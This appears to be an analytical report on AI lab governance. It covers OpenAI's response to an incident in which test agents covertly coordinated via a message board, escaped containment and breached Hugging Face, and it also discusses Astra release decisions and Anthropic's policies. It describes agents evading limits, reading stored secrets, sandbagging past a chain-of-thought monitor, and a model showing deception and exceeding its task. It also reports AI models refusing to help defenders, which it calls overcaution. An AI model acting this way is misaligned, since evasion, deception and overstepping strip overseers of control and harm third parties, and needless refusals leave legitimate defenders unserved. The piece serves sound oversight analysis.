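| 17 July | OpenAI does not say | Hugging Face's announcement that it had suffered an attack | Asked whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
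| 19–20 July | Incident responders | An alert about unusual account activity, then Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

The leaders handling the July outage did not know that the message board existed or see why communication between agents mattered. Yet OpenAI's on-call staff had investigated a message board on the same service eight days earlier. The company does not say whether anyone worked on both cases.

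The agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer that might have lost data. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert even the researchers running the test.

The response was also slow once the decisive alert arrived at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Responders did not begin stopping the tests until 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, such as access keys, and gained administrator access to part of its cloud systems.

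### The advice of 27 June

The on-call staff probably had the best chance to prevent the attack. They had connected the alert to a particular test, and they knew that its agents were communicating through a service meant for something else. If they had stopped the run, OpenAI would have lost some results that it could have collected later.

OpenAI does not explain why they advised against it. Once the alert had been traced to ExploitGym, they may have wrongly assumed there was no need to worry about it. Security staff look for intruders, and this activity came from the company's own agents, which were supposed to be hacking something.

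The behavior may also have looked familiar. OpenAI describes reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in ways its developers did not intend, as common in training and tests. An employee who has seen many models cheat could see an agent that leaves notes for other agents as one more case, much as NASA's managers came to see O-ring erosion as normal. OpenAI acknowledges that such behavior does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. A security engineer could therefore consider it a problem for the researchers, while the researchers assumed that the security team was handling it.

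OpenAI writes that the on-call staff "advised" that stopping was not required. If they only gave advice, someone else had the authority to decide, perhaps the team running the test. That team may have treated the advice as permission to continue, even if the staff meant only that they saw no emergency. Each group could then have believed that the other had decided.

### What the observations showed together

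By 5 July, different groups of OpenAI employees knew that agents had been communicating without permission for about six weeks, that some had reached the internet when they should not have, and that agents had taken control of an internal service. The first sighting apparently came from training and the second from a cybersecurity test, so a single badly built test does not explain the behavior.

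An invented example shows how much it can matter whether one person knows all this. Suppose there is a 2% chance that agents are systematically evading their limits, and that each of three warning signs is four times as likely if they are. Seeing one sign should raise the estimate to about 8%, and seeing all three should raise it to about 57% if the signs are independent. If letting a real problem continue does ten times as much harm as stopping a test needlessly, stopping is worthwhile when the chance is above about 10%. Three groups that each know of one sign would therefore let the tests continue, while someone who knew of all three would stop them.

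The example understates how much reason the staff on call on 27 June had to act, because they saw more than one sign themselves. A real problem was also likely to do far more harm than ten needless stops. After the attack, OpenAI paused some of its training and put its largest planned run on hold.

Seeing the earlier warnings together would also have changed the remedy. The trouble looked like a software flaw to the leaders handling the outage, so they fixed it, rebuilt the service and reported the flaw to the supplier. That would have been a sensible response to an ordinary break-in. But if they had known that agents had been finding ways around their limits since May, they would have had reason to expect the agents to look for another flaw as soon as the tests resumed.

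The delay may have made the model itself worse. OpenAI trained the research model during the weeks when agents could use the message board and reach the internet. Its later review found that agents shared data with one another without permission more often as one training run went on. If the late-May sighting had reached someone with the authority to pause training, OpenAI might have avoided reinforcing this behavior.

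OpenAI already had software that monitored many models' chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, and this could have helped to link the warning signs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account published with the technical report, acknowledges that these monitors did not run on the tests in question. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI had already used knowledge of the incident to improve the monitors when it made this estimate, so they might do less well against a new kind of misbehavior.

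### New rules for escalating and pausing

OpenAI is updating its plan for safety incidents with a procedure for misaligned behavior, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. Some of the procedure was still in development when OpenAI described it in August.

OpenAI is drawing up a list of behaviors that require escalation, with a set response for each level of severity. Employees will no longer have to judge for themselves whether an odd observation deserves attention. OpenAI's examples include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorized coordination between agents or between test runs. Under such a rule, the team that saw the message board in May would have had to report it, even if the agent had done no damage.

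The procedure will also specify which teams must take part in a response and who may pause or end the activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. OpenAI has not said who will make each of these decisions. The authority to approve a restart may matter most, because the tests resumed on 7 July before the people in charge understood what had happened.

OpenAI's monitoring system is supposed to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page responders at any hour. Responders are allowed to end the experiment immediately. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false. The company is also building a system to end a test automatically if nobody answers.

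A responder who is still unsure after half an hour now has a reason to stop the test. Previously, the test kept running while responders were unsure. On 19 July, the rule would have required a pause by about 12:33, two hours before agents read the stored secrets.

It is less clear what the rule would have required on 27 June. That alert was accurate, since agents were scanning the network, but responders could still have called it a false alarm because hacking was the purpose of the test. The rule is strict only if "false" means that no agent broke its limits, rather than that someone can explain the activity. OpenAI also describes the rule as part of its chain-of-thought monitoring, while the alerts of 27 June and 19 July both came from a conventional security tool. The list of behaviors that require escalation will need to cover alerts from both sources.

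The rule will cause many needless pauses. Suppose the monitors send 200 severe alerts a year, 10 of them real, and responders dismiss 80% of the false ones in time. They would then pause work 48 times a year, 38 of them by mistake. A company can tolerate this if it can resume a test after a few hours. The greater danger is that responders tire of mistaken pauses and start looking for quick reasons to call an alert false. OpenAI could watch for this by having someone outside the research teams check a sample of the dismissed alerts.

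### Local discretion or central collection

One explanation of the failure is that OpenAI left too much to the discretion of small groups. The late-May team and the on-call staff each assessed what they saw, and neither assessment led anyone to stop the agents. On this view, OpenAI should reduce that discretion, as the new triggers and the pause rule do.

Another explanation is that the groups did notice the problem, but no central function collected what they knew. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), by the security advisory firm IANS, points to gaps in monitoring and governance that let OpenAI miss warning signs. OpenAI's decision to centralize its incident process suggests that it partly agrees. The staff on call on 27 June had nothing to convey what others had learned, as prices do in Hayek's account of markets, and they may not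 have known about the sighting in May.

I think the second explanation accounts for more of what happened. OpenAI's cybersecurity tests stopped for about two days during the outage in early July, and the agents resumed their search for a way out soon after the tests restarted. A similar pause on 27 June might have achieved just as little if the people who approved the restart had known only about a technical fault. But the first explanation still fits the advice of 27 June, since the staff already knew enough to justify at least a short pause.

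Both explanations assume that senior people would have acted if they had known, but there is some evidence against this. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which carries a New York Times report, two employees emailed top executives months before the attack because they were worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said no new security measures followed.

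*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026) is a fuller Chinese-language summary of the same report. Employees said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, was not closely involved. A company spokesman replied that OpenAI takes every safety report seriously and has channels for raising concerns.

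The reporters saw the emails, so the exchange is well supported. But the emails were about monitoring in general, not the message board, which may not have existed when the employees wrote them. Executives who would not slow testing over a general worry might still have slowed it on learning that agents had reached the internet. No public evidence connects the executives' reply to the advice of 27 June, although staff who knew of the reply would have had less reason to think that anyone wanted a test stopped.

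If the account is right, escalation alone would have passed the decision to people who felt more pressure from the release schedule than the staff who raised the concern did. The 30-minute rule is useful because it lets responders pause a test without asking an executive. The rule does not settle what happens after the pause, when an executive may want to resume the test.

### Decisions missing from the reports

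OpenAI's accounts describe the agents' actions almost minute by minute but give each human decision only a sentence or two. OpenAI does not say whether the late-May team told anyone, whom the on-call staff advised on 27 June, who approved the restart on 7 July, or who decided to run the tests without chain-of-thought monitoring. The table of key events at the end of the technical report omits the late-May sighting and the 27 June advice, and the shorter account omits the 27 June decision.

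The two accounts also differ on how much was avoidable. The technical report says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In the shorter account, published the same day, OpenAI says they "should have". OpenAI concedes only in the shorter account that somebody ought to have acted differently. The company was still reviewing how its practices had shaped the response.

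Outside investigators have not supplied the missing information. OpenAI asked METR to examine the period from 26 June to 13 July, which includes the 27 June decision, but METR's questions concerned the agents' behavior. Almost all the transcripts it reviewed dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies were outside METR's scope, and METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) describes the limits of the investigation as more frightening than its findings.

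OpenAI may have good reasons not to name individuals. Employees who expect public blame will probably report less, and the on-call staff may have followed the rules they had. But the company could still describe each person's role, what they knew and whom they told. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether the new triggers address the step that failed. For example, if the late-May team sent a report that nobody read, a rule requiring it to send one would not fix the problem.

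OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and the safety committee of its nonprofit's board have taken part in reviewing the investigation and the remedies. The company does not say whether either group heard about the warnings before the attack. According to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), OpenAI has also reportedly broken up its Preparedness team and given its duties to other groups. This makes it harder to tell who would now collect such warnings.

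Another case came to light soon after the reports. According to The Next Web, outside researchers found more than 15,000 edits by OpenAI agents on a German-language wiki for programmers, which the agents had used in May as another message board. Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had known about the edits for weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, in its response, did not say what it had known or when. If Reuters is right, senior people had this information by August, but METR's investigators and the public may not have had it when they were trying to establish how long the behavior had gone on.

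More may come out through legal action. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states have asked it to preserve internal documents. The Rogers Commission could reconstruct the night before the Challenger launch because it questioned the people on the call under oath. Employees may be reluctant to volunteer similar detail, especially because OpenAI dismissed three safety staff in the fall, two of whom had worked on its investigation of the incident. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that the company accused all three of mishandling sensitive information and did not link the dismissals to the incident.

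## OpenAI's decisions on the Astra models in 2026

Between 7 August and 28 September 2026, OpenAI slowed work on its new model, Astra, released it with restrictions and cancelled its successor. These decisions came soon after the Hugging Face incident and just after OpenAI changed whom its safety staff reported to.

### The reorganization of the safety teams

In July, OpenAI announced the departure of Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose new role covered both research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. Chen wanted safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Critics thought a safety team inside research would have less power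 to delay a product.

Both could be right. Safety staff who work alongside researchers may hear of a problem months before launch, when it is still easy to fix. But if they disagree with the researchers, the executive who settles the dispute is also responsible for the research. NASA's safety staff had a similar problem after the Challenger accident, because their funding came from the activities they oversaw.

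The Financial Times then reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which tested models for catastrophic risks. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The newspaper has not withdrawn its report.

The two sides describe much the same arrangement but disagree about whether the people in it still form a team. Separate leaders are responsible for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, and OpenAI says they all report to Jain.

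Having someone compare the evidence across subjects matters more than the team's name. Constantin writes that no single team now has the whole picture, though Jain or the Safety Advisory Group might. The Hugging Face incident would have been hard to assign to one subject, since agents first evaded their limits and then used hacking skills to attack another company. But a named leader for each subject makes it harder for everyone to assume that somebody else is checking.

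### Slowing Astra in August

The table compares the three decisions.

| Decision | Source of the concern | Who decided | Rule | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Astra (7 August) | Internal tests and expert assessments | Unclear | "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity | Paused research and a later release |
| Release Astra with limits (3 September) | Tests by OpenAI and outsiders | Leadership, after the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation | Safeguards must sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm | Some legitimate security work |
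| Cancel GPT-6.1 Astra (confirmed 28 September) | Deception and exceeding its task | Unclear | Unclear, perhaps a test of behavior | A planned October release |

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and exploit them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, after several days of tests, it had concluded the previous night that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this threshold.

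That standard put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to continue, whereas Thiokol's engineers had been expected to prove that launching Challenger was unsafe. Doubt about Astra was enough to trigger stricter controls. OpenAI began monitoring all use of Astra as an agent and paused internal Astra work that did not yet meet new security requirements.

OpenAI does not name the people who raised the concern or made the decision. But the result evidently reached someone with authority within days, whereas the warnings before the Hugging Face attack had stayed in separate groups for weeks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that OpenAI also told the White House about the delay, and that this may have been the first time a leading developer committed to slowing one of its models because of cyber risks.

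The delay caused by the decision is hard to separate from the delay caused by the Hugging Face incident. After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and held back the largest planned run until 28 August. A spokesperson told Forlini (2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*) that Astra's release had slipped by some weeks, partly because of that pause and partly because the company took extra time over safety.

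OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives more detail on the effects of the new controls. On 18 August, a significant number of training and testing jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first. The company estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

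According to the same post, the most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams at once, so the 30-minute rule for pausing a test applies to all three. Alerting three teams makes it more likely that someone will understand the alert. But each team may wait for the others, like the listeners in Darley and Latané's experiment, and the research team has the most to lose from a pause. The rule would be safer if any one team could pause the work over the others' objections, but OpenAI does not specify whether one can.

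### Safeguards written after the threshold

The April 2025 framework specified when OpenAI should slow down, but not which safeguards would let it continue with a model at the Critical level. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that considers OpenAI's restructuring a major loss for the public, points out that the company had intended to update the framework before any model reached that level. The group argues that OpenAI improvised its measures for Astra.

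Safeguards are hard to design for abilities that no model has yet shown, and OpenAI may have learned a lot from testing the actual model. But a company that writes its standard late already knows what its model can do and roughly when it hopes to launch, so it may unintentionally choose a standard that the model can meet. OpenAI also judged for itself whether it had met the new requirements, and does not say who approved the restart of the largest run on 28 August.

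On 18 August, OpenAI promised to revise the framework to cover safeguards during training as well as after release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes containment during research, alignment tests and monitoring for internal use, and protections against misuse after release.

### Releasing Astra with restrictions

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached the Critical level, the first to do so. OpenAI released the model two days later, less than four weeks after first saying it might reach that level.

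The strongest evidence for the rating came from tests by OpenAI's experts. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), they asked Astra to attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, and supervised it without offering any ideas. Astra broke into a version of the browser in 29 hours. The experts found that this version lacked some of the usual protections, so they had Astra try the official one, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

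Outside testers had less alarming results. The security company Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have used this result to argue for a lower rating, but it chose the stricter one even though that would delay its product.

OpenAI then let the public use Astra but limited its most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers, and planned to give more defenders access later. Forlini reports that the testers included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure.

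These limits can also hinder defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would prevent some legitimate work to fix flaws. Forlini describes a recent example of this kind of harm. When Hugging Face was fighting off OpenAI's agents in July, it tried to use Anthropic's models, but they refused to help, so it turned to an open-source Chinese model. Excessive caution hurt defenders in that case, just as wrongly withholding a model would have.

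### The risk that leadership accepted

OpenAI also released Astra knowing that it could not monitor the model as well as its predecessor. Developers worry about sandbagging, in which a model hides a dangerous ability by deliberately doing badly on a test. OpenAI's testers told Astra to sandbag on questions about dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor that read Astra's chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of the answers Astra deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch Astra reliably if the model sandbagged covertly.

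The UK government's AI Security Institute also found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. But the institute had limited time and did not finish testing Astra as an agent, the kind of use that went wrong in July.

In Astra's favor, the model seemed much less likely to misbehave than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face attack. GPT-5.6 Sol went after forbidden targets in 56% of attempts, and Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also stresses that the worrying monitoring results came largely from tests in which staff had told the model to evade detection.

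However, the good and bad results are connected, because a model that is better at hiding its reasoning may also be better at passing a test of good behavior. Whoever approved the release had to weigh better test results against a reduced ability to check them. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in every setting.

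That approval followed OpenAI's usual procedure. According to the system card, an internal report on the safeguards informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and then the OpenAI leadership's decision that the safeguards were sufficient. The card's sentence describing these steps does not show whether anyone in the group disagreed.

### What the board's safety committee did

The Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board could have delayed Astra, but its role in this release is unclear. According to the system card, the advisory group and the leadership decided on the safeguards. OpenAI's safety posts of 7 and 18 August and 1 and 3 September do not mention the committee.

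The committee has delayed other models. Not For Private Gain quotes court testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that it had twice "formally requested a delay". He added that its questions or requests for data had ended up delaying a model on many other occasions, and that the company had not pushed back. Kolter had earlier declined to say whether the committee had ever used its power, so this testimony is the best public evidence that the power is real.

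The evidence would be stronger if Kolter had said which models the committee delayed and for how long. A company may never push back because it respects the committee, or because the committee asks only for delays the company can easily accept. Not For Private Gain also found no public sign that the committee, whose members are part-time directors, has its own staff. Without staff, the committee would have to rely mostly on what the company tells it, as the old board did when Altman reportedly misinformed it about GPT-4.

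The committee gained a technical expert soon after the release. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported on 9 September that Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later worked on model testing for the US government, would join the committee. A member who can critically read the test results depends less on a summary. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, describes the committee's remit as safety and security practices across OpenAI, which should include restarting a training run as well as releasing a model.

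### Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it had scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports Jain's explanation that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back for directions. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) also describes an agent that did not stay within the scope of its tasks.

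Jain explained the decision publicly, but that does not establish who made it. It is also unclear which rule the decision was based on. The framework's ratings for cybersecurity, biology and self-improvement measure a model's capabilities, so they do not obviously cover deception. The decision fits better with OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o update to treat deception as a possible reason to block a launch. Since the summer, OpenAI has also required new alignment tests that can block a model from internal use, and GPT-6.1 Astra may have failed one of them.

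OpenAI gave up a planned release and probably much of the value of the work behind it. But the loss was smaller than it would have been for a first release, because customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra.

The cancellation is good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes hold back a model because of how it behaves. OpenAI had released the sycophantic GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts, but the two cases may differ mainly in the strength of the evidence. If GPT-6.1 Astra failed a test that OpenAI had set beforehand, staff didn't need to persuade an executive to act on a vague concern.

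A preset test that stops a release without anyone having to argue for it is in some ways better than escalation, because it does not depend on anyone's courage. However, it works only for problems that someone has thought to measure. To judge whether escalation worked, an outsider would need to know who first noticed the deception, whether that person had to press the point, and whether anyone senior wanted to release the model anyway.

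The timing also made caution easier. After the Hugging Face attack, state attorneys general were asking questions, and another incident could have badly damaged OpenAI. A hold made without outside scrutiny would be stronger evidence that the company puts safety first. OpenAI may have made such holds without announcing them, since it confirmed this one only after a newspaper reported it.

After cancelling a release, the company still has to decide what to do with the model internally. Jain said OpenAI wanted development to be safe "no matter whether that's in the company, or when we ship it to users". With access to research systems, a deceptive model that exceeds its instructions could do more harm inside OpenAI than a customer's copy could.

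### Robinson's objection to trial and error

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in the same period. Robinson argued in an essay in The Atlantic that a company that learns by trial and error guarantees periodic failures.

The events of the summer support much of this argument. OpenAI introduced stricter isolation and wider monitoring only after its agents had attacked another company. Such failures are close to inevitable over time. If, hypothetically, each new model has a 10% chance of causing an unforeseen incident, the chance of at least one incident over ten models is about 65%, even if the company never makes the same mistake twice.

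The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is a partial counterexample, because OpenAI acted before the model reached the public. Trial and error is also less dangerous when the trials are small and contained, but the July attack happened during a test whose containment failed. The important question for Robinson's argument is therefore whether OpenAI can make its experiments safe even when they fail, which more careful approval of releases would not achieve.

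### Three dismissals

On 1 October, three days after the cancellation became public, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees. Tomek Korbak was the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and also studied why Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. Mikita Balesni worked on alignment tests and on an effort to get several companies to limit the loss of monitoring. Jasmine Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

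According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Forlini quotes him as saying, "Talking to METR was my job." Balesni said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organizations, and he denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

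Wang said that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. In their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that she had received access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. They write that she accidentally opened a sensitive message and told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI replied that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*. The company told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a memo OpenAI shared, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

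Outsiders cannot settle this from public evidence. Both sides seem to accept that Wang opened an executive's email, but they dispute how it happened and whether it justified dismissal. For Korbak and Balesni, much depends on what the rules were. OpenAI calls them clear, but according to the letter, policies for the unprecedented investigation were still being developed as it went on. Balesni says he discussed his outside work with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. If so, he did much of what a cautious employee would do.

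A company has good reasons to control such information. Details of Astra's safeguards could help attackers, and an evaluator can learn a lot without seeing everything. Safety staff cannot be exempt from secrecy rules just because their work is important.

### What the dismissals may do to warnings

The effect on other employees depends on what they believe happened, whether or not OpenAI was right. An abrupt dismissal without a public explanation can strengthen the unspoken rules against speaking up that Detert and Edmondson described. Korbak et al. warn that former colleagues have become afraid to speak.

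Fear of reporting a problem would do the most harm when only one person has noticed it. Suppose that each employee who notices a problem has a 50% chance of reporting it, and that fear lowers this to 20%. The chance that at least one person reports the problem then falls from 97% to 67% if five people notice it independently, and from 50% to 20% if only one does. Often only one person notices an early sign of trouble, such as a strange message in a test log.

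The most direct effect may be on conversations with outsiders, since Korbak and Balesni believe they lost their jobs over such conversations. Altman had promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators more access to OpenAI. But evaluators with that access still need employees who will explain which results look odd and which records are worth reading. If employees answer only the exact question asked, an evaluator with full access could still miss the problem.

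The effect may be smaller. In July, 394 OpenAI employees signed a public letter asking for ways to slow AI development, which suggests that many were willing to disagree openly. Those who work on model behavior have also just seen the company cancel a release over the kind of problem they study. An employee could reasonably conclude that it is safe to warn a manager but risky to talk to METR.

The three sent their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's Mission Advisory Council. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise on outside auditors, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. They did not ask for their jobs back. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations. The committee could also privately examine the evidence for the dismissals and tell employees whether it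 found them justified, which would reassure employees more than a statement from the executives who made the decision.

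## Release decisions at Anthropic

Anthropic's policy assigns most safety decisions to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, whereas at OpenAI it is often unclear who made such decisions. Anthropic's board usually learns of the decisions afterwards, so a lot depends on what staff tell the two and on whether anyone can make them change a decision.

### What the two decision-makers control

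The officer judges Risk Reports with the chief executive. Anthropic also has the officer review major contracts, make sure safety work gets enough resources, decide how to interpret the policy and propose changes to it. An officer who finds a rule too strict can therefore interpret it more loosely or propose a new one.

Anthropic does not specify what happens if Amodei and the officer disagree. If both must approve, the arrangement resembles Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchy, whose benefit depends on separate judgments. Their judgments may not be fully separate, because both read the same report and the officer works for the company Amodei runs.

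Afterwards, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust also see the internal criticism of the report. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request an outside review of any Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Otherwise, the policy requires an outside review only if a model can automate AI research and the public version of the report omits important information.

The board and the trust must approve any report that relies heavily on the risks from other developers. This rule also gives the two decision-makers a reason to argue that the risk is low in absolute terms, because they can make that argument without anyone else's approval.

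Anthropic also promises to show the full report to at least 200 employees. Until July 2026 it promised this to everyone with regular clearance, who now receive a lightly redacted version. The company said that as it grew, some information had become too sensitive to share so widely. It has more than 5,000 employees (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*), so 200 is less than 4% of them. Employees who see only the redacted version may not be able to tell whether something they have noticed contradicts the full report.

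### Reporting a breach of the policy

Employees who think Anthropic has broken its policy can report it anonymously or by name. Under an earlier version of the policy, anonymous reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is also in charge of carrying out the policy. Staff can now choose among several recipients, including an executive who does not report to the officer. Complaints about the officer can go to a member of the board.

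Anthropic promises to investigate each report, protect the employee from retaliation and update the board every quarter, even on reports it could not substantiate. In February 2026, it also gave staff a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. That should help employees who believe they need solid data before speaking up.

However, the channel is for reporting breaches of the policy, and an employee may think a release is unwise even though it breaks no rule. Fewer concerns count as breaches when the policy contains fewer firm commitments.

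### Stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's older policy set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and required stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, for models that crossed them. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, it had not established that the model had crossed this threshold but could not rule it out, so it applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution.

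The safeguards included classifiers, which are separate models that screen for dangerous requests and answers, and tighter security for the model's weights. Anthropic could release the model with these protections instead of holding it back, which was much less of a burden than a delay would have been.

The policy also helpfully placed the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to release Opus 4 under the ordinary safeguards. Since October 2024, Anthropic had required a positive argument that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold, instead of relying on tests specified in advance.

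Eight days before the release, however, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had already excluded attacks by highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider a state had compromised. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger from weapons knowledge was large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, which it considered more likely than theft of the model. It also reasoned that few employees were capable of such a theft.

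This reasoning may be sound, but a company that changes a standard days before the standard applies cannot easily show that the launch date did not influence the change. OpenAI had a similar problem when it worked out its safeguards for Astra after finding that it needed them.

Anthropic had also relaxed a rule after breaking it. In its first year under the policy, it completed one set of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying the shorter one had led to rushed work. Publishing the lapses made it easier for outsiders to object, but openness only partly protects against normalization of deviance, as NASA's experience with O-ring erosion showed.

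### The 2026 revision and its critics

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026. The old version implied that the company would pause development and release if it could not implement the required safeguards. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organization GovAI, that the new version dropped this commitment. It also turned some demanding requirements, such as security strong enough to stop theft by a state, into recommendations for the whole industry.

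Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It also introduced Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals, which it calls ambitious but does not treat as binding.

Anthropic mainly argued that it cannot control the overall risk alone. If it paused while less careful developers continued, they would set the pace of development, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the strongest models. It also argued that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could force a pause.

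Encode's Nathan Calvin accused Anthropic of abandoning its commitment to slow down or stop when it could not give enough assurance about risk. He also objected to a separate compliance framework, which he said had no binding provisions on internal use. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei defended both documents as necessary for flexibility. Amodei also argued more broadly that Anthropic can raise industry standards much more effectively if it remains at the frontier.

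How much Anthropic gave up depends on how firm its old promise was. Williams and Freund point out that a footnote already let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones. They had also doubted that the company would ever pause. They first reacted rather negatively to the revision, but came to think it was better to be honest about constraints than to leave in place a promise the company would not follow in practice.

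Even so, breaking the old promise to pause would have been embarrassing. Williams and Freund expect that acknowledging high risk in a Risk Report and defending the release anyway would attract less attention than breaking such a promise. They suggest that Anthropic could, with little sacrifice, have required the board's approval for models above a certain capability level. The revision left that decision with the chief executive and the officer.

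The new policy contains some conditional promises to delay. If Anthropic has a model that can automate AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It makes a similar promise if all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards and it has fallen behind them. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless competitor, where the pressure to release would probably be greatest.

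### Keeping Mythos from the general public

Anthropic withheld its Mythos-class models from general access until June 2026. In April it gave a preview version to selected organizations so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools.

A delay of this kind reduces the risk while it lasts. Suppose that defenders fix a tenth of the remaining flaws each week. About 35% of the flaws would be left after ten weeks, and about 12% after twenty. The second ten weeks remove far fewer flaws than the first, so at some point further delay no longer reduces the risk enough to justify making legitimate users wait. Waiting alone, however, would not have made Opus 4's knowledge of weapons less dangerous.

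Amodei listed the Mythos delay among the steps that had cost Anthropic a lot commercially and made its models safer. He acknowledged that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each step. Mowshowitz did not suspect a scheme behind any of them, but he thought other legitimate considerations had forced Anthropic to take several of them. If that was true of Mythos, the delay is weaker evidence of how the company would decide when free to choose.

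### Incidents that nobody had flagged

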